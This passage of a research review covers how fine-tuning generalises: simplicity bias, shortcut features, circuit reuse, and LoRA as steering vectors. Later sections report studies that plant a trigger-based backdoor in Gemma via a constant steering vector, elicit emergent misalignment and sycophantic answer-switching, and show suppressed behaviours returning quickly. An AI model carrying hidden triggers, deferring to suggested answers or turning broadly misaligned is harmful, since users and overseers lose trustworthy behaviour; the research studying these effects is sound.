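Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which they could set each feature's difficulty exactly. For a linear feature, one threshold separates the classes. For a "slab" feature, the classes alternate in bands along the axis, so the network has to learn four thresholds for five bands. Each feature predicts the label perfectly by itself. One dataset had 50 features, one linear and 49 with five bands.

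Shuffling a feature's values across the test examples shows whether a trained network used that feature. It breaks the feature's link with the label but keeps its values similar to those seen in training, so it is a cleaner test than deleting the feature. Shuffling the linear feature brought the networks' AUC down to 0.5, where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Shuffling all 49 slab features left the AUC at 1.0 and hardly changed the output scores. The result was the same with 249 complex features and one simple one. The networks were able to learn the slabs, and reached 100% accuracy on them when the linear feature was missing.

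They then made the linear feature predict only 95% of labels and paired it with seven-band features that could predict all of them. The networks still relied only on the linear feature and scored about 95% on new data. Their training accuracy was above 98%, so they had apparently memorised many of the training examples that the linear feature couldn't predict, without learning the seven-band features.

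The same thing happened with images that stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone. Neither averaging several networks nor adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered examples, made the networks use the complex features.

This result is much more extreme than the partial blocking in the two-pathway models. A likely reason is that a slab feature is of little use until several hidden units work together, and by then the simple feature has removed most of the error. Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer and a three-band slab. The network reaches a low test error within a few steps, while the weights on the slab feature have barely moved. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani,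 Batra and colleagues extended the theory to any number of complex features and found that networks trained on real photographs depend on only a few directions in the input.

Gradient descent may not be the only cause of simplicity bias. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes work in which untrained networks with random weights are biased toward simple functions because of their activation functions. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that, among fine-tuned versions of the image model CLIP, those with a stronger simplicity bias did better on unfamiliar kinds of images but were less robust to adversarial attacks.

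### Features a pretrained model can already extract

BERT, an early pretrained language model, can learn from fine-tuning to wrongly infer "the judge followed the lawyer" from "the lawyer followed the judge", because the two sentences share all their words. Yet a separate classifier can recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked why fine-tuning would favour a worse feature, such as word overlap, when the model already represents a better one, such as who did what to whom.

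They call the feature that determines the label the *target* feature and the unreliable one the *spurious* feature, and propose that two quantities determine which one a classifier learns. *Evidence* is the share of training examples that contain the spurious feature without the target. If that share is zero, the features always occur together and the data give no reason to prefer either.

*Extractability* is how easily a model can learn to detect a feature, measured by minimum description length (MDL). MDL is the total number of bits needed to send someone the labels that say which sentences contain the feature. You send the labels in blocks, and before each block you train a classifier on the blocks already sent. Each new label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gave it. A feature that the model picks up from a few examples needs few bits in total. The ratio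 MDL(spurious)/MDL(target) is above 1 when the target is easier to extract.

Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned models to recognise grammatical sentences in 20 artificial datasets. In one, the target was agreement between subject and verb, and the spurious feature was an opening word such as "often". They raised the evidence in steps from 0% to 50% and recorded the lowest level at which the model performed almost perfectly. The rank correlation between the MDL ratio and the evidence needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. The easier the target was to extract, the less evidence the models needed. When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, the models often used it with no evidence.

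These correlations are useful for prediction, but they are weaker evidence about the cause than they might seem. Lovering and colleagues let all the weights change while measuring extractability. In the grammar datasets, they measured the target feature's extractability by training the model to separate examples with both features from examples with only the spurious one. Fine-tuning with evidence requires much the same distinction, so the correlation partly compares two measurements of how quickly the same model learns the same thing. They note that they have not shown a causal link.

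In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with reinforcement learning. GPT-2 continued the openings of film reviews, and a second model scored how positive each continuation was. The reward favoured positive text if the prompt contained the target feature and negative text otherwise. The table shows how much evidence GPT-2 needed before it earned high rewards on prompts with only the spurious feature.

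| Target feature | Spurious feature | MDL ratio | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dash at the start | An even number of spaces | 5.64 | None |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 0.65 | 1% |
| A rating of at least 6 out of 10 | The word "review" after the rating | 0.57 | 5% |
| An even number of spaces | A dash at the start | 0.19 | 50% |

The order is what Lovering and colleagues would predict, although the team tested only a few tasks and discarded runs that failed on prompts with neither feature. Prompts with only the target feature are a harder test because none appeared in training. More evidence clearly helped on these prompts only in the rating task. In the other tasks, GPT-2 may have learned not to rely on the spurious feature without learning the target as a general rule.

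In the last task, GPT-2's reward on prompts with both features dropped sharply at 50% evidence. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had started writing negative text whatever the prompt contained. At that evidence level, three quarters of the training prompts rewarded negative text, and counting spaces is very hard for GPT-2. If they are right, GPT-2 learned a general propensity to write negative text because the feature that should have controlled the behaviour was too hard to extract.

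### What recent work has changed

Chou and Hoang (2026) found in *When Data Imbalance Helps* that a strong shortcut can make the better feature easier to learn, although gradient starvation suggests it should always make it harder. They trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five integers is odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest integer is odd or even, and they varied how often it gave the right answer in training. They counted a run as a success if the model at some point correctly answered all 2,048 test examples, which were chosen so that the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

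| Shortcut correct in training | One layer, one head | Two layers, two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 33% of runs | 0% of runs |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

Their explanation starts from the same shrinking error as gradient starvation. Once the model has learned the shortcut, the examples that fit it produce almost no gradient, and the 10% that contradict it produce most of it. At the end of training, the gradient from the contradicting examples was about 9 times larger than from the rest in the one-layer models, and 17 times larger in the two-layer models. The one-layer models still never learned the rule, so a large gradient is not enough by itself. With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 two-layer runs reached a perfect score, but 15 of those 21 later lost it.

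Whether a shortcut keeps a network from learning another feature depends on whether some training examples contradict the shortcut and whether the network can represent the other feature. Shah and colleagues' networks also had examples that the noisy feature could not explain, but the networks memorised those examples instead of learning the other feature.

Recent work on large language models mostly confirms the earlier findings. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 and the open model Tülu 3. Developers train such models on many separate datasets, each with its own format and phrasing, and the models learn to associate these incidental patterns with particular behaviours. For example, some models rejected true facts when a question came in a particular format. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward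 Superior Generalization* (2026) argues that the loss on a text falls as soon as a model learns one easy feature, such as a familiar phrase, even if it has not learned the deeper ones. Repeating the difficult examples more often lowered the loss on new text.

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) distinguishes several shortcuts that a fine-tuned language model might learn. It fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters on data where sentence structure correlated with subject area. A model trained on this data might memorise the exact prompts, or associate a subject area with particular words or with the grammar itself. Testing only with the training prompts would not distinguish these shortcuts.

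The phrase "gradient starvation" is now also used more loosely. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) uses it to describe common, easy tokens taking up most of the training signal while rare, informative ones get little. In this usage answer tokens compete with each other, whereas the original term refers to competition between features of the same input that predict the same answer.

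### When the feature already controls the output

A removal test works well for the brightness of a cat picture, because brightness has nothing to do with being a cat. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, point out that many so-called spurious features in language do matter to the correct answer. A director's name should not affect whether a model judges a film review to be positive, but the word "not" should, so a change in the model's answer after removing "not" does not indicate a fault. A better test for such words keeps them in place and varies the context, but a new context introduces new difficulties. For example, on sentence pairs with heavily overlapping words where one sentence does *not* imply the other, the same RoBERTa model scored 56.2% on one test set and 93.6% on another.

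The sentence "You always speak in Spanish." is like the word "not" in this respect. A good model should change its language when the sentence is removed, so a test in which the model then responds in English does not show that it was using a shortcut.

The classifiers also differ from the Spanish experiment in that they have to separate two classes, so no fixed output can solve their task. In the Spanish experiment, a model could fit the data perfectly by always answering in Spanish, without extracting any feature. Simplicity bias, taken literally, therefore predicts a general propensity to answer in Spanish. Gradient starvation predicts the opposite, because the sentence has already removed most of the error that would train such a propensity. GPT-4.1's return to English fits starvation better, though conditionalization to the exact wording would produce the same result.

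The older experiments are of little help with such cases because their networks either start from random weights or have to learn a new link between a feature and a label. BERT may represent the subject of a verb very well before fine-tuning, but that has no effect on a grammar label it has never produced. Extractability measures only how easily the model can detect a feature. The Spanish sentence and the remark about Venus are about equally extractable, since both are fixed strings that any language model can detect at once, but only the Spanish sentence already controls the answer's language.

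*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents a method for cases where narrow training data make a model rely on a factor such as a misaligned persona or a political slant. The method blocks the new reliance but keeps whatever use the pretrained model already made of that factor. The paper argues that removing the factor altogether could damage abilities the model needs.

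*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a prompt's effect on the output before training may be a more useful measure than extractability. The study fine-tuned models on 50 demonstrations of one trait, such as cooperation, and measured the side effects on 23 others. The side effects of requesting the trait in a system prompt predicted those of fine-tuning with a rank correlation of 0.58. The side effects of fine-tuning other models on the same trait were a better predictor, at 0.71, and forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 were a worse one, at about 0.35. These results come from a single run per condition. The correlations are between traits in the answers, so they show which other traits a fine-tuned habit tends to affect, but not which part of a prompt the habit depends on.

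## Fine-tuning that strengthens circuits the model already has

Most of the evidence so far comes from toy networks or the outputs of trained models, so it doesn't directly show whether fine-tuning a language model strengthens an existing pathway. To investigate this, several research groups have located the components that perform a task before fine-tuning, then examined the same components afterwards.

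### Finding a circuit by patching

Each layer of a transformer runs several attention operations, called *heads*, in parallel, followed by an *MLP*, a small network that processes each token position separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a shared list of activations, which later layers take as input. You can draw the model as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and an edge wherever one node's output feeds into another. A *circuit* is a part of this graph that can perform a particular task largely by itself.

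*Activation patching* identifies the nodes that matter. For the Spanish request, a researcher could run the model on a maths question that includes the request and save the activations, then run it on the question alone, replacing one head's output at the last position with the saved output. If Spanish becomes much more likely, that head carries information about the request. *Path patching* replaces the head's output only in the input to one later component, so it tests the edge between the two.

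To check a circuit, researchers disable everything outside it, often by replacing each outside head's output with its average over many prompts. *Faithfulness* is the circuit's accuracy on its own divided by the full model's accuracy.

*Cross-model activation patching* runs the fine-tuned model and the base model on the same prompt, and copies a head's output from the fine-tuned model into the same head of the base model. If the base model gets better at the task, the copied output contains whatever fine-tuning improved. The improvement also shows that the two models encode the information in compatible ways, because the patch wouldn't work otherwise.

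### The same heads with a stronger effect

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced cross-model patching to study *entity tracking* in Llama-7B, which is far weaker than current models, and three fine-tuned versions of it. Their prompts list seven objects in seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and end with "Box F contains the". Guessing at random among the seven objects gives 14% accuracy.

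| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy using only Llama-7B's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

The circuit has 72 heads in four groups, which act in sequence. "Structure reader" heads collect information where the box in question first appears in the prompt. "Position detectors" act where the box's letter appears again at the end, and compute the matching object's position in the list. "Position transmitters" pass that position to the last token, where "value fetchers" attend to the object and copy it to the output.

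So the model tracks an object mainly by its place in the list. When the team copied the position heads' outputs from a prompt about the third box into a run on another prompt, the model tended to name the third object there. (The role of the structure readers is less certain, because it rests only on where they attend.)

Random sets of the same number of heads got almost every question wrong. In the two arithmetic models, Llama-7B's circuit by itself did better than all of Llama-7B, so the original heads had become more effective. Reaching the full 82% took additional heads. A search of those two models from scratch found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72, and the added heads performed the same functions.

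Copying the value fetchers' outputs from either arithmetic model into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to the fine-tuned model's. Copying the position transmitters' outputs also helped a lot. However, the copied heads came from the larger circuits, and a late head's output depends on what earlier layers computed. So the experiment shows that the improvement passes through the value fetchers, but not that training changed those heads in particular.

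In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned an even older and smaller model, GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, on the same task they tested, *indirect object identification*. The model has to complete sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to" with the name that appears only once. "Name mover" heads copy that name to the output, and "S-inhibition" heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name.

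The correct name's score exceeded the repeated name's by 3.55 on average before training, by 11.56 after three passes through the data, and by 26.83 after a hundred. Most of the gain came from heads that were already in the circuit. After three passes, heads that had not been in it contributed about 2.2 of the circuit's 11.5 points. One of the main name movers attended less to the repeated name, and a backup head, which takes over if the name movers are disabled, became a name mover itself. This is roughly what the balanced two-layer model predicts, since strong pathways grow faster in that model.

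Fine-tuning also strengthened the "negative name movers", which lower the correct name's score. A component can therefore get stronger during training without helping to produce the answer. Earlier work identified these heads as suppressors of copied tokens, so stronger copying may give them more to suppress.

Chhabra and colleagues then trained the original model on wrong answers. In one dataset, each sentence ended with a random name that hadn't appeared earlier in it. After three passes through the data, the correct name barely outscored unrelated ones, and the S-inhibition heads were suppressing both names in the sentence. In another dataset, the answer was always the repeated name. After five passes, the score difference had fallen to −11.06. The name movers now copied the repeated name, and the negative name movers had switched to suppressing it.

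The changes were again concentrated in the original circuit, even though training had reversed what some of its heads did. Retraining on correct answers restored the original mechanism and made it stronger than before.

### When the model starts out doing the task badly

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that these studies either used tasks the models could already do well or fine-tuned on general data. For example, GPT-2 gets about 98% of the name sentences right without any fine-tuning. Wang, Hu and colleagues instead chose five kinds of maths problem that Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, mostly gets wrong. Full fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 18% to 79% on addition and subtraction, from 16% to 92% on number sequences, and from 19% to 91% on least common multiples.

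Wang and colleagues scored every edge with a gradient-based approximation to patching and kept the top 5%. Most nodes stayed in the circuit during training, but edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes, mostly in the middle layers. They conclude that fine-tuning reorganised the connections into a new circuit.

They also used these changes to guide training. They repeated the fine-tuning with LoRA, giving a higher rank to the five layers where the most edges had changed. Accuracy on number sequences was 92.2%, compared with 81.7% when five random layers got the higher rank.

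Wang and colleagues' results conflict with the earlier studies less than they seem to. Prakash and colleagues' main test kept the 72 heads along with all the connections among them, so it could not have detected rewiring. A node also stays in a circuit as long as some of its edges do, so edges look less stable than nodes almost by definition. Both teams could be describing the same heads with different connections. Wang and colleagues did not test whether individual heads kept their functions.

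How well a model already performs a task seems to affect how much fine-tuning changes its circuits. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B throughout fine-tuning and found that components shifted less on tasks the model had already mastered. Small prediction errors on those tasks would have this effect.

But the model's initial competence can't fully explain why these studies' results differ. On a pronoun task where the model started above 85% accuracy, training still replaced many of the important components, and the circuit changed substantially even when initial accuracy was 100%. Attention components changed more than MLPs, so the two earlier studies' focus mainly on attention heads can't explain why they found so much continuity. All these studies also used different methods to find circuits, and nobody has run those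 methods on the same models and tasks.

Chen and colleagues also trained only the 800 components in the initial arithmetic circuit and froze the rest. This worked about as well as training 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLPs. If the existing circuit were the best place for the update, training it should have worked clearly better.

An established circuit can become less important later in training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) followed OLMo-2-1B through pretraining on about 4 trillion tokens. For most of that time, its circuit for the name task scored 50 to 70% on a measure of how much the task depends on it. After a final stage on curated text, the score was 9 to 13%. The study also found that disabling random components sometimes did as much damage as disabling the circuit. If a circuit fails when certain heads are disabled, that is therefore weak evidence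 that those heads matter, unless random components are also disabled for comparison.

### Old abilities beneath a thin change

Another way to study fine-tuning is to test whether the old ability is still there afterwards. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used artificial tasks for which they knew exactly what the model had learned. They pretrained a small transformer to count letters in strings, mostly *a*, then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more *b* than *a*, so the model could answer correctly by counting *a* and adding one.

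They tested the model on strings with and without this pattern to see whether it relied on the shortcut. When counting *b* had made up only 0.1% of the counting tasks in pretraining, the fine-tuned model usually did well only when the pattern held. When counting *b* had been more common, the model learned to do it properly, provided that some training strings broke the pattern. The model relied on the shortcut when pretraining had left it with only a weak ability to count *b*.

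The models that used the shortcut kept the ability to count *a*'s. Removing 5 to 15 neurons made them count *a*'s again and damaged the new skill. A simple classifier could also recover the number of *a*'s from the models' activations. Jain and colleagues call the learned addition a *wrapper*, a small change on top of an old ability. The change was small mainly at low learning rates. With a learning rate ten times higher and no shortcut in the data, the model's attention patterns changed.

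They found something similar in models that write short children's stories. After fine-tuning to avoid plot twists, some models wrote a twist in 12% of stories. Thirty steps of training in the opposite direction raised this to 44% or 56%, depending on the learning rate used in the earlier fine-tuning. A control model that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12%, but reached only 31%. A behaviour that has nearly disappeared from a model's outputs may therefore be quick to restore.

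### Larger and more recent models

Two 2026 studies support the case that newer models also reuse existing circuits. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters to follow the prompt when it contradicts what they learned in earlier training. One method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. On one benchmark, DPO raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-1.5B followed the prompt from 59% to 96%.

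Gupta and Gupta searched for the eight most important heads separately in each trained model, and every time found seven or eight of the starting model's top eight. The most important heads for a task that required recalling facts from memory included none of these. They also measured a direction in the starting model's activations that separated answers based on the prompt from answers based on memory. Subtracting this direction from the trained models removed most of the gain. However, these starting models had already been through instruction training, and Gupta and Gupta note that finding one stable direction and one stable set of heads cannot rule out new computation elsewhere.

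*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studies an undesirable case, in which a model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly often switches to option B if the user adds "I think the answer is B." In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, replacing the outputs of eight attention heads with the outputs they produce without the cue reversed 69 to 92% of these switches. Doing the same with random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. Copying the base model's query and output weights for the relevant heads into the aligned model barely changed how often it switched, so alignment training had not built the behavior into those weights.

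They also swapped attention patterns between two successive versions of the same model, one of which followed cues more strongly. Swapping the patterns in six middle layers moved each version 61 to 73% of the way to the other's level of cue-following. Much of the difference therefore lay in where the model attends before the cue reaches the heads they had identified. Their circuit analyses cover models with up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest current models.

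A circuit can get stronger without getting larger. The circuits for boxes and names grew during fine-tuning, but *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA fine-tuning roughly halved the size of the circuits studied. The LoRA-tuned models also became noticeably worse at predicting general text, so some of the shrinkage may come from damage to other parts of the model.

### Reuse does not show which prompt feature got the credit

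Goat-7B became better at tracking boxes after training on arithmetic data that contained no boxes. Gupta and colleagues found a clearer case when they fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue such as "I think the answer is B." In chat format, the model followed such cues at least as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples.

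Part of the effect comes from the chat format, which base models handle badly. Adding eight ordinary dialogue turns to the prompt, without any training, raised the rate from 22% to 69% on one set of questions. Fine-tuning seems to have made existing heads active in a new format. The influence of the user's suggestion grew even though no training prompt contained a suggestion, so no training step could have credited it as a predictor of the answer.

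Conversely, training can credit a new prompt feature while reusing old knowledge. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) taught a two-layer transformer artificial facts, the equivalent of a landmark's country or the year it was built. In pretraining, 80 filler tokens before each fact indicated which kind of fact came next. The model came to depend on these tokens, and its accuracy was close to zero when a prompt instead gave examples, in the style of "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon,".

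Fine-tuning on such examples for half of the subjects taught the model to infer the kind of fact from the examples, and it could then also recall facts about the other half. Fine-tuning also worked when the training examples kept one to five filler tokens, too few to identify the kind of fact reliably. The model now used a different cue to reach the same stored facts. Examining only the components that store the facts would show that the model reused them, but not that the cue had changed.

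In the Spanish example, a circuit study could describe the existing circuit as strengthened whether the model now responds more strongly to the request or answers in Spanish more often in general. To tell these apart, a researcher could make two hybrids of the original model, one with the trained weights of the components that detect the request and the other with those of the later components that raise the scores of Spanish words, and test each with and without the request.

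## Whether fine-tuning adds one fixed direction or changes particular prompt tokens

Measuring how training changes a model's activations is a more direct way to distinguish a stronger pathway from a general propensity. In the simplest case, fine-tuning shifts the activations in one fixed direction on every prompt, which gives the model a general propensity. Fine-tuning could instead change the activations at a few particular prompt tokens, which then influence the answer through attention. There is good evidence for both, and they are compatible.

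### Adapters that act like a steering vector

A LoRA adapter of rank $r$ changes a layer's output from $Wh$ to

$$Wh + \sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i\,(a_i^\top h)$$

Here $h$ is the layer's input, $W$ is the frozen weight matrix, and training sets the vectors $a_i$ and $b_i$. Each term adds a direction $b_i$ with a strength $a_i^\top h$ that depends on the input. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) therefore describes LoRA as a set of steering vectors with adjustable strengths. In principle, an adapter could learn an $a_i$ that matches only activations following a request for Spanish, so that it adds $b_i$ only after such a request.

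In several tasks, adapters seem to make little use of this ability. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's open model Gemma 3 12B on data that imply something without stating it. In one task, the training answer was always the riskier of two options, but neither option was labeled as riskier. They then tested whether the model would describe itself as a risk-taker. In another, the model learned the distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities, and they tested whether it could identify City 12345.

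Researchers trained a rank-64 adapter on a single layer and recorded the vectors it added at 40 token positions, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about naval history. For nearly every pair of vectors, the cosine similarity had an absolute value close to 1, so the adapter was changing activations along nearly the same line in both texts. This is the most direct evidence so far that narrow training can produce a general propensity.

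Wang and colleagues then trained a single steering vector from scratch, with the model's weights frozen. On the tasks without a backdoor, the vector did at least as well as the adapter. Some of the vectors they extracted from adapters were easy to interpret. For a model trained to make safe choices, the output tokens closest to the vector included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

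They suggest that the model already has a representation of the general concept, such as risk, which many of its circuits use. Training finds a vector that activates this representation, and the model's behaviour changes wherever those circuits operate. For the city and function tasks, however, the trained vector had little similarity to the direction one would expect, which is the difference between the activations for the real name and the code name. Different training runs also produced quite different vectors.

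An absolute cosine near 1 shows that two vectors lie along nearly the same line, but they could differ in length or point in opposite directions. The "constant" steering could therefore still vary in strength with the input. In the city and function tasks, the vectors trained from scratch acted only on the code name's tokens, so they had an effect only when the code name appeared. Only the risk tasks used a vector at the same position in every prompt, the last token before the answer. A fixed vector extracted from an adapter in the function task matched the adapter's performance in early layers but generalised less reliably.

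Reinforcement learning gives similar results. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues used it to train one steering vector at a time on maths problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed over half of the accuracy gap between the base model and full training. It mostly raised the probability of starting the answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt gave the base model about three quarters of the same gain. The effect was much weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. For image-generation models, *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) found no advantage for a LoRA over steering vectors of the same size.

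### How a constant vector can produce conditional behaviour

Wang and colleagues used a constant vector to train a backdoor into Gemma, which would seem impossible. The model had to choose the risky option when a particular system prompt was present and the safe option otherwise, with the same vector added to the last prompt token in both cases. It made the right choice in almost 100% of new examples of the same kind. When tested on whether it could report having a backdoor, it failed, as did the model with a LoRA adapter.

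Attention can explain this result. Let $h$ be the activations at the last prompt token, $v$ the steering vector, and $k_j$ the key of an earlier token $j$. Leaving out normalisation, the attention score for that token becomes

$$(W_Q(h+v))^\top k_j = (W_Q h)^\top k_j + (W_Q v)^\top k_j$$

where $W_Q$ is the matrix that computes queries. The vector $W_Q v$ is the same for every prompt, but the last term is large only if the prompt contains a token whose key matches it.

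Suppose a prompt has 50 tokens with equal attention scores, so each has a weight of 0.02. If the vector adds 4 to the trigger token's score and nothing to the others, the trigger's weight rises to 0.53. If the value at that token already points towards risky choices, the model now makes a risky choice. On a prompt without the trigger, no key matches the vector, so the vector changes little.

Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping the vector in place but restoring the original model's queries at the last token. When they did this in all layers, the trigger stopped working. The evidence, which they describe as preliminary, does not show that the trigger's values pointed towards risk before training.

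The final softmax also produces conditional effects, as Sinii and colleagues note. If a vector raises the score of a Spanish word by 3 relative to all other words, a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.95, while 0.0001 becomes only 0.002. The vector therefore changes the probability most where Spanish was already fairly likely.

An unconditional change to the activations therefore need not create a general propensity. In the Spanish example, a constant vector could make the model attend more to any request for Spanish. The model would then follow such requests more strongly but still answer in English without one, which the opening section called a stronger pathway.

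### Why training finds the broad solution

Emergent misalignment raises the same issue with a different prompt feature. If every training example gives bad medical advice, the model could learn to give bad advice only on medical questions. In the forum post *narrow misalignment is hard emergent misalignment is easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues found this narrow result hard to get. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, their model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't help much. When they added enough to eliminate the general misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

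They succeeded by adding a penalty when the model's predictions on non-medical questions moved away from the original model's. The penalty used KL divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. A model trained with a weaker penalty could also appear to have no general misalignment, but it became broadly misaligned when the team scaled up the learned weight change. A removal test on that model would have missed a general tendency that was present but too weak to show.

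Turner and colleagues compared narrow and general solutions for a steering vector, a rank-1 LoRA and a rank-32 LoRA. In all three setups:

- The general solution reached a lower loss on the medical training data, typically with a smaller weight change.
- Random noise of the same relative size increased the narrow solution's loss faster.
- When they removed the penalty from a narrow model and continued training, it became generally misaligned again. (They report this for the steering vector and LoRA without giving results for each rank.)

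One explanation suggested in the comments under the post is that the narrow solution needs a gate that recognises medical questions, and any mistake by the gate adds a lot to the loss. Suppose the general model always gives the training token a probability of 0.9, for an average loss of 0.11. A narrow model also gives it 0.9 on 95% of the questions, but its gate fails on the other 5%, where the probability drops to 0.01. Its average loss is 0.33, three times as high. Misbehaving on other subjects doesn't raise the general model's loss, because those subjects don't appear in the training data.

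Another commenter doubted this, since language models are very good at recognising medical questions. Someone replied that even slight uncertainty would make the narrow model less confident. Nobody in the discussion had measured whether the model's confidence in bad advice depends on how medical a question looks. Someone also pointed out that the narrow model was trained with an additional penalty, so it would be expected to fit the medical data less well. When training continued without the penalty, gradient descent moved away from the narrow solution, which partly answers this objection.

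If the gate explanation is right, training had to build the condition that limits bad advice to medical questions, because the model had no existing tendency to give bad advice only on those questions. But the model already has a reliable gate for Spanish, which opens whenever someone asks for it. Training might then strengthen the model's response to those requests as easily as it could add a general tendency to speak Spanish.

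Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning-rate schedule while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, looking for a better combination of low training loss and broad alignment. No schedule gave a much better one. In tests with at least 200 questions, no run scored more than about 4 points out of 100 higher on alignment than another run with a higher loss. All these runs used LoRA, so the study provides little evidence about other training methods.

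They also measured how fine-tuning changed the activations at the last token of each prompt. The changes on test prompts resembled those on training prompts, but it took many directions to describe them well. The match improved steadily as they used more principal components of the training changes, up to 128. The update was therefore broad, but it did not add one constant vector to every prompt. Test prompts whose original activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts also changed in ways more similar to them, as expected from the kernel $K$.

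The original model influences which questions get misaligned answers. Zhang and colleagues used its activations on a test prompt, before any narrow fine-tuning, to predict 20 to 50% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards. Scores from the pretrained model, before any instruction training, correlated only weakly with the final scores, at about 0.2 to 0.3.

Training doesn't always find the broad solution. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on insecure code. With low-rank LoRA, 3.4% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data. Rank-1 LoRA moved the activations towards a direction associated with misaligned answers, while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away from it. In their account, a generally misaligned character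 is a shortcut that reduces the loss, but a method with enough capacity can learn the insecure code without it.

However, full fine-tuning on openly harmful medical advice did produce broad misalignment, in more than 20% of answers. Steering the model away from the misaligned direction during that training raised the rate from about 24% to about 50%. In a separate test, removing the direction from an already misaligned model cut the rate only from 21% to 10%. A single direction therefore doesn't account for all of the behaviour, at least in this model family.

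Small details of the data can also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few examples of good behavior seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, largely because the examples differed in length.

### Swapping the stored prompt

The *KV cache* stores the model's keys and values for earlier tokens. Fine-tuning may change how the model processes the prompt, or how it writes the answer from this cache. Swapping the cache between the original and the fine-tuned model separates these two effects.

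Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, fine-tuned three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks, with a separate LoRA for each. They had the original model generate answers using the fine-tuned model's cache, and vice versa. They replaced the cache entries of all prompt tokens but the last, of the whole prompt, or of both the prompt and the answer.

Four of the tasks were conventions, such as always answering in German or refusing every request. The original model mostly followed the new convention when it used the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model mostly stopped following it when it used the original model's cache. The exceptions were lowercase writing, which transferred only about half of the time in Qwen2.5, and step-by-step reasoning, which Llama kept doing with either cache, as it had sometimes done before training.

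Four more tasks concerned dispositions: three kinds of emergent misalignment and a tendency to agree with false claims. These dispositions also transferred substantially, but often only when the exchange included the last prompt token or the answer tokens. For example, after training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model gave none with its own cache, but 4.8% of its answers were misaligned when it used the fine-tuned model's cache throughout.

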